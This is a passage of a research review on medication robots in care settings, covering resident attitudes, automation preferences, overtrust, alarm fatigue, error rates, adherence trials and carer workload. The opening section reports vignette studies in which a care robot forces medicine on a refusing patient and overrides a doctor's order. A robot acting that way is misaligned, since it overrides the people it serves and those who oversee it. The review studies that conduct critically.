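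The interviewer then asked residents how they would feel if a human nurse had done the same thing. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know that she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others found a human less frightening because they could ask her to explain. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Residents may therefore object to the robot partly because they would have nobody to argue with. If so, a robot that immediately connected a resident to a nurse might bother people less than one that only repeated its instructions, though the interviews didn't test this.

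#### What the stories can't show

Readers of the story don't learn whether the patient has capacity, so their reactions can't show how people would distinguish a competent refusal from a confused one. Compulsory hospital treatment is also an unusual setting, where the law may allow doctors to treat some patients against their will. And the nurse knows the patient could manage without the medicine, which makes force hard to justify. An 83-year-old interviewee objected to the robot's behaviour for this reason, saying that the medication "wasn't necessary". Readers might have been more forgiving if the medicine had been essential, as insulin is for some patients.

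In the study by Laakasuo and colleagues, whenever the robot respected the patient's wishes, it also disobeyed the doctor. Readers who approved may have valued the patient's autonomy, or they may have liked a robot that questions orders, and Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that both interpretations are possible. The difference matters for real care robots because a robot that can override a doctor's instructions can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

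Finally, the robot in the story does something far more extreme than any dispenser does, and the experiments offered no milder options, such as a fifth reminder, a locked drawer or a message to the patient's son. It is also easier to defend a stranger's right to refuse medication than your own mother's when she is refusing her heart tablets for the fourth day running. People's opinions may be different in that situation, and stories like this one can't measure how they would act.

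### Recording a dose without asking

For most robots, the question is much milder, such as whether to record a dose without first asking the resident. In a study by You and Zhou comparing three ways to log a dose, 32 of the 53 people recruited tried all three. Of these 32, 17 preferred automatic logging with an undo button, 12 preferred to confirm each entry, and only three preferred full automation.

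| | Confirm each entry | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (32 people) | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Autonomy and control, out of 5 (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance, out of 5 (32 people) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |

Confirmation and an undo button both did clearly better than full automation, but the differences between the two weren't statistically significant, so the results don't show that undo is better. The autonomy ratings exaggerate the problem with full automation, because the questionnaire asked people whether they could confirm decisions before the system acted and whether they could easily undo them. The fully automatic version had neither feature, so anyone who answered accurately would have given it a low score, even if they didn't mind lacking them. The preference ranking is better evidence, since people were free to rank full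 automation first and few did.

You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, and their preferences were different. Five preferred full automation, three preferred the undo button and three preferred confirmation. Some of those who chose full automation had poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor, or found small buttons hard to press. Confirming every dose gave them one more thing to remember and do. Others found automation convenient.

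Even people who liked full automation wanted limits on it. One wanted the final say over changes to prescribed doses, and another wanted to confirm possible medicine mix-ups. The three who preferred confirmation were mostly worried about privacy, including continuous monitoring and data leaving the home without their knowledge. An undo button wouldn't reassure them, because deleting a log entry doesn't bring back data the system has already sent.

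Although eleven interviews can't show how common these views are, they show why a design that suits most people may be a bad choice for some of the residents who need the most help. But residents with poor memory may also be the least likely to notice that the robot has recorded a dose they never took. Full automation makes the system easier for them to use while removing a check on its mistakes, so somebody else would have to review the record.

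You and Zhou propose matching the amount of control to the risk. A routine action with mild consequences, such as a reminder, can be automatic as long as the system makes clear what it is doing. A routine action with more serious consequences, such as logging a dose, should come with an undo button. Rare and serious actions, such as changing a prescription, should need explicit confirmation. Participants broadly agreed about reminders, with 25 considering them suitable for full automation. They were split on routine logging, where 18 selected full automation and 18 selected required confirmation.

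An undo button is a sensible starting point, but it helps only when the robot's action can be reversed. A resident can delete a wrong log entry, but she can't take back a tablet she has swallowed or a message about a missed dose that her daughter has already read. For actions like these, it is better for the robot to ask first, unless the delay would be dangerous.

The participants used placebos or empty medicine containers, so a wrong entry could not make anyone ill. They also took part in only a single session. After six months of confirming four doses a day, many people might come to prefer automation or start pressing "yes" without looking. "Full automation" meant only that the system recognised the medicine and logged it, so the results do not directly show whether people would let a robot decide to lock a dose away or call a carer.

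### Agreeing in advance

A resident could make some of these decisions before the robot arrives. For robots that push people to do rehabilitation exercises, Sorell and Draper suggest that the user and the provider agree at the start how far the robot may go. For medicines, a resident might agree that the robot can call her son if she hasn't taken her insulin within half an hour, but never if she misses her vitamins. The robot would still act without asking her that morning, but it would be doing what she had asked for. This also fits the nursing home residents' wish to choose the robot's services, and You and Zhou's recommendation that automation settings be adjustable.

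Suppose a resident has agreed that the robot will call her son when her blood sugar is low, but one morning she tells it to stop calling him. If she has capacity, she is entitled to withdraw her agreement, and the robot should stop. But she may be confused because her blood sugar is low. The robot can't reliably tell the difference, so someone has to speak to her. A fair compromise might be for the robot to call a nurse she has already accepted, rather than her son, and to leave the settings alone until the nurse has talked to her.

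If a resident loses the capacity to decide about her medicines, her earlier agreement is still good evidence of what she wanted, but it can't settle every new decision. She may have agreed to automatic logging when she took two tablets a day and could read the screen, but now she takes nine and can't read it. Her carers would have to decide whether the arrangement is still in her best interests. The yearly medication review that NICE requires in care homes would be a good time to check the robot's settings, with an earlier check whenever her capacity or her medicines change.

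## Do people notice when a care robot is wrong?

Most of the safeguards described so far, including the undo button, depend on somebody noticing the robot's mistake. If a dispenser gives a resident someone else's tablets, the last chance to stop the error may be her noticing that they aren't hers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting a machine's incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting its correct advice under-reliance. Overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, leads to over-reliance. Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but residents may refuse the wrong tablet from a robot they rated highly or take it from one they rated poorly.

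### A robot contradicts someone's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 adults a video filmed from the viewpoint of someone at home with a talking robot. The robot logs a mindfulness session at the user's request, then announces that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers it as being due at 5 p.m. Participants imagined being the user and chose when, if at all, to take the medicine.

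Each participant saw one of four versions. In two, the robot used its records, which included an iPad using the family's shared account, to explain the discrepancy. In the other two, it only stated the time. The robot was also either sociable, greeting the user, recalling earlier conversations, expressing empathy and gesturing, or reserved, giving only the necessary information.

| Version | Robot's time (4 p.m.) | User's memory (5 p.m.) | Neither |
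|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, sociable | 28 | 13 | 2 |
| Explains, reserved | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| Doesn't explain, sociable | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| Doesn't explain, reserved | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 113 | 53 | 10 |

Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% sided with the robot. The figure was 63% when the robot explained itself and 73% when it didn't. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points.

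The explanation had a much clearer effect on whom people blamed. Without the explanation, 50% thought the user had made a mistake, usually by misremembering, and 5% thought somebody else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% blamed somebody else. About a fifth blamed the robot either way.

People's choices varied with their explanations. Of those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who suspected that somebody else had changed its information. But participants chose a time before they gave their reasons, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

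These results don't fully support the tendency towards overtrust that Wang and colleagues see in them, because the video doesn't show which time was right, and people do forget when their medicines are due. The 16 people who thought the robot was at fault but followed it anyway are better evidence of overtrust, though even they may have reasoned that an hour would make no difference. The participants, whose average age was 41, were also judging the memory of a character in a video, not their own. A resident who has taken a tablet at five o'clock for years might be harder to persuade, unless she no longer trusts her memory.

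### Older adults with a live robot

In *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults*, Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues (2023) tested a robot's advice in person at the University of Plymouth. An actor playing a pharmacy assistant gave each of 30 people aged 60 or over two boxes of pretend supplements without explaining what they were. The actor introduced NAO, a small humanoid robot, as a professional health adviser and told participants to ask it about the boxes. The robot then recommended a third supplement to half of the participants.

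On a scale from 1 to 7, those 15 people on average agreed moderately that they would have taken the extra supplement if it had been real. They mostly didn't feel that robots should stay out of such matters, though their answers varied more on this. The paper doesn't report what percentage would have complied. Its abstract links higher trust to higher compliance, but Giorgi and colleagues didn't measure that relationship directly because the group was so small.

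The robot's recommendation was also sound, since it matched symptoms the participants had reported, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed bad advice. They had little information for judging the advice, because the boxes were unexplained and a person in authority vouched for the robot. A resident whose doctor has just changed her tablets is in much the same position.

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory did include a mistake. Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022), in *Friendly but Faulty*, had the robot tell ten of 17 participants to take the red pill as their daytime supplement, although a label in front of them marked it as the night-time one. The robot asked whether the instruction was clear and then corrected itself. Trust averaged 3.12 out of 5 in this group and 3.67 among the seven people who saw no mistake. The paper doesn't report how many people spotted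 the error before the correction.

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) counted how many people mentioned errors made by a robot that fed them with a spoon. Each participant had nine feeding trials, the last six of which included three deliberate errors. The robot might bring an empty spoon, tilt the spoon out of reach, drop food on the person or fling food at them. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the robot had performed as expected. Eight of nine younger adults mentioned errors, compared with four of nine residents of an independent living facility. The residents' trust ratings didn't change significantly.

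The groups were small, so the gap could be due to chance. Some of the older adults may also have noticed the errors but been too polite to mention them, or never expected much from the robot. None of them had used a robot before, whereas half of the younger group had. Still, these mistakes were much easier to spot than one wrong white tablet among several others.

Trust questionnaires may also be a poor guide to how older people judge a robot. In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, participants watched the Stretch robot work and then fail at a task. Questionnaires that use human terms, such as "sincere" or "moral", didn't fit the participants' ideas of what makes a robot trustworthy.

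### Trained staff

Nurses and doctors should be better at catching mistakes in their own field. Gombolay, Hayes and colleagues, in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, studied nurses and doctors on a labour ward because they worried that people might trust a physical robot too much. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), from the same research group, describes how labour nurses responded to software's recommendations for managing a simulated ward's resources. The simulation carried out the recommendations that nurses accepted, and nurses made their own decision whenever they rejected one.

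| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 129 good recommendations | 114 (88%) | 15 (12%) |
| 127 bad recommendations | 15 (12%) | 112 (88%) |

This is the most encouraging result on overtrust in this field, but the errors were easier to notice than they would be in real life. Some of the bad recommendations were impossible to carry out. They also came together in one trial, so a nurse who had seen two absurd suggestions had good reason to doubt the third. In everyday use, a medication robot is more likely to make a single mistake after months of being right.

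When a robot is rarely wrong, people who check its recommendations carefully can overrule many more good ones than bad ones. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. People who judged them as accurately as these nurses did would catch about nine of the ten mistakes, but they would also overrule about 115 good recommendations. Anyone doing this every day would be tempted to stop checking, and for minor decisions that might be sensible.

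The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestions they received were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

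Those figures compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, so part of the drop is the loss of useful help. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback on X-rays. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These drops are still harmful but much smaller, perhaps because participants had already given their own answers.

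*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice shifted clinicians' choices by similar amounts whether the advice was good or poor. When the AI advised against a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

| Experiment | Could people tell that the machine was wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|
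| Medication time, on video | Not for certain | 68% of those choosing a time followed the robot |
| Supplement advice, live | The advice was sound | Moderate agreement that they would have taken it |
| Feeding, live | Yes, by watching | 4 of 9 older adults mentioned errors |
| Labour-ward simulation | Yes, from their training | Nurses rejected 88% of bad recommendations |
| Mammograms | Yes, but with difficulty | Most radiologists' ratings were wrong when the suggestion was |

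The labour-ward nurses and the radiologists had opposite results, so being a professional isn't enough to explain who catches mistakes. How hard the advice is to check probably matters more. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A nurse can see at once that a plan for the ward won't work, but the right reading of a mammogram or the best treatment for sepsis is much less obvious. By the same reasoning, a resident might well notice a reminder at the wrong hour but miss one wrong tablet in a sealed bag of nine.

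None of these participants had lived with the machine for months. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most important case is the user who has grown overconfident after many uneventful interactions, and that single-session studies can't capture it. If so, the experiments may underestimate overtrust in a home where the dispenser has been right every day for months.

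### Alerts that staff stop believing

False alerts tend to make people rely too little on a system. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 nursing commentary, describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex, an example of alert fatigue. The commentary also describes a novice who relies too much on the system, delaying a report that a patient is getting worse because it hasn't flagged anything. A carer could make the same mistake if a medication robot wrongly logs a dose as taken.

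Alert fatigue is well documented in hospitals. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 scoping review, reports frequent false alarms, delayed responses, and more than half of nurses silencing or disabling alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, a nurse recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. The alarm had been silenced, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but recovered less well than staff had hoped.

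Staff ignore some alarms more than others, though. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour slowed the response to low-severity ones by the same amount. Busy staff seem to keep responding quickly to urgent alarms by letting minor ones wait. They couldn't do that if a robot sent identical alerts for a missed vitamin and a missed insulin dose.

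Care home staff deal with fewer monitors, but they have their own reasons to doubt alerts. Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025), in *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, surveyed staff at three homes in western Canada that had used under-bed sensors to report when residents got up. Although 80% found the information useful, only 54% trusted the notifications. Overloaded Wi-Fi delayed some alerts, and housekeepers dislodged sensors when they moved beds. The staff's distrust sounds more like reasonable doubt than fatigue, but the survey didn't measure how often they ignored an alert.

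The 16 or so missed-dose alerts a day in the earlier hypothetical example would hardly be tiring on their own, but carers may also be answering call bells, bed sensors and fall cameras.

### Remedies

Warning people that a machine is unreliable doesn't always work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't help people work out which answers are wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail. For instance, a medication robot could tell a carer that nobody has updated its prescription list for 12 days, or that it detected an empty compartment but can't confirm that the resident swallowed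 the tablet.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the explanation mainly changed whom people blamed. That could still be useful at home, because someone who suspects that a grandchild has been playing with the iPad knows whom to ask.

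In *Friendly but Faulty*, people trusted the robot about equally after a mistake whether it apologised warmly (average trust 3.12) or coldly (3.11). It isn't clear that designers should want a warm apology to restore more trust, since some loss of trust is reasonable after a robot points to the wrong pill.

Presenting a chatbot as the health department's did help community health workers judge its advice. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), workers shown this framing followed only 9.1% of the chatbot's wrong answers while trusting 90.5% of its correct ones. This is surprising, because one might expect an official label to make people defer more. The scenarios were also fairly clear-cut, so researchers should repeat the experiment with carers and medicines before a care home relies on this framing.

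A second check is useful only if the person checking has independent information. A carer who compares the tablets with the current prescription can catch a wrongly packed bag. If she sees only the robot's own record and a prompt to confirm it, she will probably press "yes". Each request also adds to alert fatigue, so a home would do better to save second checks for new prescriptions and high-risk medicines such as insulin.

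*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* describes programmes that reduced alert fatigue by combining technical changes, such as personalised settings and fewer unnecessary alarms, with better teamwork. A care home could apply the same idea by having the robot alert staff immediately about insulin and list missed vitamins in a daily summary.

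## Are medicines taken more safely when a machine dispenses them?

A medication robot can improve safety even if it makes mistakes, as long as it makes fewer than the people who would otherwise hand out the tablets. Care home staff make quite a few mistakes, and so do the doctors and pharmacies that prescribe and supply the medicines.

### How often people get it wrong

The usual UK reference is *Care homes’ use of medicines study* (Barber, Alldred and colleagues, 2009), which covered 256 residents in 55 homes. Pharmacists reviewed each resident's records, and the team compared the delivered medicines with the prescriptions and watched two drug rounds per resident, so the study didn't rely on staff to report their own mistakes. Residents took eight medicines on average, and 69.5% of residents had at least one error.

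| Type of error | Errors found | Share of opportunities | Average potential harm (0 = none, 10 = death) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 153 | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| Monitoring, such as a missing blood test | 32 | 14.7% | 3.7 |
| Dispensing by the pharmacy | 187 | 9.8% | 2.0 |
| Giving the medicine | 116 | 8.4% | 2.1 |

A dispenser in the home mostly affects the errors in the last row, which make up 24% of the 488. About half of these 116 errors were missed doses, and a machine with a timer might well prevent many of those. But even a machine that gave every dose perfectly would leave three-quarters of the errors in place, including the monitoring errors, which had the highest potential for harm. It would also pass on the pharmacy's mistakes, such as the wrong contents that Barber and colleagues found in 2.3% of dispensed items.

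Newer figures are harder to use. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a more recent systematic review, identified 47 studies of medication errors, but it describes incident reports as inconsistent and staff as afraid of punishment. Official counts are also incomplete. Denmark registered 108,111 medication errors in 2018, half of them in municipal home care, according to *User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care* (Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr, 2021). The Danish Patient Safety Authority estimates that people report only 10–20% of errors, which would put the true total between about 540,000 and 1.1 million. A home may report few errors because its staff are afraid to report them, so direct observation gives a better baseline, even when it is 17 years old.

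Observed rates vary too. In an American study that Barber and colleagues cite, researchers watched staff give medicines in nursing homes and found errors in 22% of cases. Szczepura, Wild and Nelson (2011), in *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care*, used barcode scanners in 13 homes to record every attempt to give a medicine at the wrong time, to the wrong person or after a doctor had stopped it. Their definition of an error includes mistakes that the scanner caught before they reached the resident, so their results aren't comparable with Barber and colleagues' 8.4%.

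### Adherence

People collect most of their doses from these machines.

| Dispenser | Users | Length of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evondos | 27 home care patients | About 27 days each | Collected on time after 98.7% of alerts |
| spencer | 46 adults at home | 6 months | Above 95% every month |
| Dispenser tested in Calgary | 23 adults at home | 6 months | 98.4% |
| Medherent | 99 adults with serious mental illness | Median 830 days | 92.9% |

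The first two results come from Suzuki, Takahashi and Tofukuji (2024), *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home*. Patel, Ivo and colleagues (2022) describe the research with spencer users in *An In-Home Medication Dispensing System to Support Medication Adherence*. Neither study had a control group, so it is unclear how many doses the same people would have taken from an ordinary pill organiser.

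In a Calgary trial reported in *Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system*, Arain, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) randomised 50 people aged 50 or over who took at least five oral medicines. Average adherence over six months was 98.4% with the dispenser and 91.2% without it.

However, the researchers measured the two groups differently. The dispenser logged a dose as taken if the user removed the pouch within two hours. People in the control group marked missed doses on a paper calendar. Both methods can exaggerate adherence, since people don't swallow every dose they remove, and someone who forgets a dose may also forget to mark it. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than seven points.

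From week 15, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The control group had improved from 85% in the first week to 93% in the last, perhaps because filling in a calendar also served as a reminder. But the gap in the last week was still nearly seven percentage points, and about a third of each group had dropped out by the end, so the trial was too small to show that the benefit had disappeared.

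Medherent has the longest record. Unick and colleagues analysed 125,198 scheduled doses and found that 90 of the 99 users collected more than 80% of theirs, a common threshold for good adherence. The lowest rate for any user was 44%. People collected fewer doses at weekends and in the mornings, but psychotic symptoms and cognitive problems at the start made no clear difference.

The paper also states that African American users had a 29% lower dispensing rate than White users. This figure probably refers to odds, because the statistical model is a logistic regression and even its low-probability group collected more than 90% of doses. A 29% drop in the odds would reduce a 93% chance of collecting a dose to about 90%. That gap is much smaller than the wording suggests, but it is still worth investigating.

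### Wrong doses and technical failures

A high adherence figure is a poor guide to how often the machine breaks down. In *Novel remote electronic medication supply model for opioid-dependent outpatients with polypharmacy*, Allemann, Dürsteler and colleagues (2017) followed two patients in Basel, whom they call John and Mary, for 659 and 953 days. Both had HIV and were receiving treatment for opioid dependence. John also had moderate Alzheimer's disease, and Mary had a history of stopping her HIV medicines. A clinic kept their opioids, while a Medido dispenser in each home released most of their other tablets once a day.

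Technical errors affected 4.0% of John's doses and 7.2% of Mary's. Pouches got stuck, or the machine cut them in the wrong place. Support staff fixed 85 of the 92 errors remotely and the other seven at the patient's home. Mary was supposed to call the hotline when a pouch was badly cut, but she sometimes opened it with scissors instead. After a year she got a new dispenser, and the faults that needed a pharmacist's attention almost disappeared.

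These percentages aren't comparable with the 8.4% error rate of care home staff, because a jammed pouch that a pharmacist releases from a computer isn't a missed dose. Allemann and colleagues believe the faults didn't stop patients from getting their medicines. The faults did make more work for staff, who had to respond to unexpected alerts.

Allemann and colleagues report no case in which a machine released the wrong tablets, but this doesn't rule out such errors. When an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. The two dispensers had 1,566 days of monitoring at one dose a day, so they could release the wrong tablets as often as about once in 520 doses. In the hypothetical group of care homes that gives 160 doses a day, that would be up to about two errors a week.

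Some failures come from how people use the machine. Suzuki and colleagues tested a Japanese dispenser called Fookkun in the home of a 71-year-old woman with diabetes. Unlike most of its competitors, it has no lock, so its owner can take the drum of medicines and leave in an emergency. After the 2011 earthquake, some people had become ill in shelters without their medicines. But three times the woman opened the door to get her medicines out and they fell into the machine. Suzuki and colleagues don't consider it suitable for people with advanced dementia.

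A more elaborate machine, the HiDO HomeCare System, recognises the user's face and films them taking the dose. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, tested it in a clinic with 35 people who had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, each with a carer. The machine dispensed vitamin C, which the participants did not swallow. All 35 pairs dispensed at least one dose, but there were 17 lesser errors and two critical ones, defined as errors that stopped the machine from dispensing correctly or at all.

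Two critical errors occurred in 35 short supervised sessions, both among the first 15 pairs. That would be a poor record for a finished product, but this was a prototype. More than half of the users said they would need technical support. The manufacturer helped run the test.

Trials this small will miss most rare failures, and they don't test for deliberate attacks. In 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the software that controls TUG, a robot that carries medicines and supplies around hospitals. An attacker on the hospital's network could have used them to take control of the robots. The manufacturer, Aethon, released fixes. Home dispensers need similar protection, because the remote access that let staff in Basel fix 85 faults without a visit could also let an intruder release or withhold doses.

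Regulators' incident reports and recall notices can reveal rare faults that trials miss, but they can't provide an error rate because they don't record the doses that went well. They also depend on somebody recognising a fault and reporting it. Mary, for example, mentioned the fault in her machine only when staff came to refill it.

### Health

Parkinson's disease should be a good test of a dispenser, because patients need their tablets at precise times. *A randomized controlled efficacy study of the Medido medication dispenser* (Hannink, ter Brake and colleagues, 2019) randomised 111 Dutch patients who took medicine at least four times a day. Nineteen people in the dispenser group, about a third, never started using it, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

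After six months, the remaining dispenser users had improved by about three points more than the control group on a 100-point disability scale. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 5.6 points worse to 11.6 points better. Quality of life declined slightly more with the dispenser. Hannink and colleagues didn't measure adherence, so it's unclear whether the dispenser failed to improve the timing of doses or improved it without helping users.

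Dispenser users did much better in one subgroup, the 39 people with more advanced disease, where they gained 14.7 points relative to the control group. But this was one of eight subgroups. If a treatment does nothing, eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result. The dispenser users in this subgroup also started 18 points below the controls, so they had more room to improve. The result justifies another trial, but not giving dispensers to everyone with advanced Parkinson's.

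In the Japanese case, too, the woman missed fewer doses with Fookkun, but her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, stayed the same. She had previously missed only one or two doses on weekend evenings, so a large change was unlikely. The machine helped her in another way when it called her two daughters and her pharmacist one evening because she hadn't taken her medicine. The family then discovered that she had fallen ill in a supermarket and was in hospital.

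John and Mary had the best clinical results. The amount of HIV in their blood stayed below the detection limit almost throughout, although Mary's had exceeded 250,000 copies per millilitre before she resumed treatment. The dispensers don't explain all of the improvement. Before they had the dispensers, John's viral load had fallen when his clinic made him come in every day, and Mary's had started falling after her carers persuaded her to take her medicines again. More plausibly, the dispensers helped them keep taking their medicines.

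A pill organiser may do just as well as a dispensing machine when a nurse is also helping. *Cost Analysis of a Home-Based Nurse Care Coordination Program* (Marek, Stetzer and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial with older Americans who had trouble managing their medicines. One group got a nurse and a pill organiser, another got a nurse and a dispensing machine, and a control group got neither. This design separates the effect of the machine from the effect of the nurse. The machine didn't save any more money than the organiser.

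Two later papers differ on what the trial found about health, but neither reports that the machine was clearly better than a pill organiser. *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality of life improved in both nurse-supported groups, and that the machine's small advantage wasn't significant. Arain and colleagues write that only people with the pill organiser improved.

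Salmensuu and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found no strong evidence that dispensers improve any outcome, but moderate evidence of lower blood pressure and better blood sugar control. However, they use "dispenser" broadly, and the moderate evidence comes from punch cards and boxes with compartments, which have no motor, alarm or connection to a carer.

### Why the figures flatter the machines

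The people in these studies are better than average at using a dispenser. The Calgary clinic excluded patients with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, and recruited 50 participants from 517 posted invitations. Mertz and colleagues describe similar selection in home care generally, yet two of the studies in their review found that about a third of users may have been unsuitable, in some cases because they had few problems with their medicines. If someone already took 97% of her tablets, high adherence with a dispenser does not show that the machine helped.

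Researchers also leave out some of the worst periods. Unick and colleagues excluded any run of 14 or more missed doses, assuming that the person was in hospital, on holiday or taking medicines in another form. This assumption is probably right for most gaps. But if someone on two doses a day ignored the machine for four weeks and collected all their other doses that year, their figure would be 100% instead of 92%. The 92.9% also excludes afternoon doses, many of which were for as-needed medicines.

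Mary's case shows how far the machine's log can differ from what a patient takes. When the alarm interrupted her, she sometimes pressed the button, left the pouch and forgot about it. She skipped her medicines on 21 days in eight months and kept the unopened pouches in a drawer. The machine recorded that she had collected them on time, and staff learned about the skipped doses because she told them.

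Follow-up is also often short. The Evondos users had their robots for less than a month on average, so the machines were still new and nurses were probably paying attention. The Medherent results are more reassuring, because adherence rose slightly with each year of use. But that study had no control group, and everyone in it lived in supported housing or had a treatment team, so staff support may explain much of the result. The device's developer also held the research grant, although university researchers did the analysis.

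### From private homes to care homes

None of these trials tested a dispenser in a care home for older people. Some Medherent users lived in staffed group homes, which is the closest comparison, but their average age was 49. The residents in Barber and colleagues' study were 85 on average, and many knew little about their own medicines, so they would have been less likely to notice a wrong tablet.

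Without a dispenser, people in private homes often rely on their own memory, while care home residents have a member of staff who brings the tablets and can see whether they swallow them. Barber and colleagues thought that staff errors, though a problem, were probably less frequent than residents' own lapses would be if they lived at home. A dispenser therefore has less room to improve adherence in a care home, and if staff stop coming at medicine time, the home loses its best check on whether residents take their tablets.

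Dispensers could still help with some causes of missed doses. Staff told the researchers that they were constantly interrupted and that morning rounds coincided with most of their other work. Other tasks wouldn't interrupt a dispenser. Staff in the building could also respond to a missed dose much faster than a relative in another city.

Other causes of error would remain. Staff had trouble finding residents who were walking around the home, and a dispenser in a bedroom wouldn't solve that. Many staff found inhalers difficult to give correctly, and machines that release packed tablets can't dispense inhalers. Changing a prescription partway through a four-week supply was a problem with the homes' existing packs, and would be with sealed pouches too.

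In April 2015, John's flatmate, who had sometimes taken the pouches out of the machine for him, died suddenly. John moved into a supervised care home, which took over his medical care, and he stopped using the dispenser.

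## How does the work of carers change?

In Finnish home care, carers may visit a client up to five times a day to give her tablets. A medication robot can replace most of those visits. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues measured the effect in eastern Finland in 2021, comparing 64 clients who received a robot with 46 who didn't. On visits that involved medicines, carers recorded how many minutes each task took, from Monday to Friday, before the robots arrived and again one and two months later.

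| | Before | 1 month | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in five days, robot group | 878 | 93 | 66 |
| Visits in five days, comparison group | 670 | 668 | 668 |
| Recorded minutes, robot group | 6.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Recorded minutes, comparison group | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Minutes adjusted for visits, robot group | 54.2 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| Minutes adjusted for visits, comparison group | 75.2 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

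More than nine in ten medication visits disappeared in the robot group, while the comparison group's visits barely changed.

The recorded minutes only make sense as minutes per visit, although Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues label them as minutes per client over five days. With that label, they seem to show that the robots more than doubled the work. In the comparison group, 5.15 minutes on each of 670 visits, divided among 46 clients, comes to 75 minutes per client, almost exactly the 75.2 minutes in the adjusted results. The two later figures for this group match just as well.

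The average visit got longer because the short visits disappeared. Before the robots, carers mostly came to hand over tablets, which took 2.6 minutes on average. Afterwards, they came mainly to load the robot, which took nearly 11 minutes by the second month, and to explain medicines or the robot.

If the minutes are per visit, the total per client over five days fell from about 89 minutes to 24 and then 17, a saving of about 72 minutes. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues emphasise a saving of 19 minutes, which is lower because they adjusted for the number of visits per day. The robot saves time mainly by making visits unnecessary, so holding the number of visits constant removes most of the benefit from their estimate.

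The home care organisation had 800 carers and had bought 110 robots. If each robot saved 72 minutes every five weekdays, the total would be 132 hours, or between three and four full-time posts. Each client also had about 13 fewer medication visits. If each visit required a ten-minute journey, carers would save about another two hours of travel per client.

The trial compared people living where the organisation was introducing robots with people living elsewhere, rather than assigning robots at random, but carers thought both groups could use one. The choice of area is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The bigger limitation is that the trial excluded people with memory disorders, so the savings may not apply to them.

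The form also missed some of the carers' work. Carers filled it in only on visits that involved medicines, so if a carer stopped handling a client's tablets but still helped her wash, the visit would seem to have been dropped. The form had no place to record work away from the client's home, such as phoning her about an alert.

### New tasks

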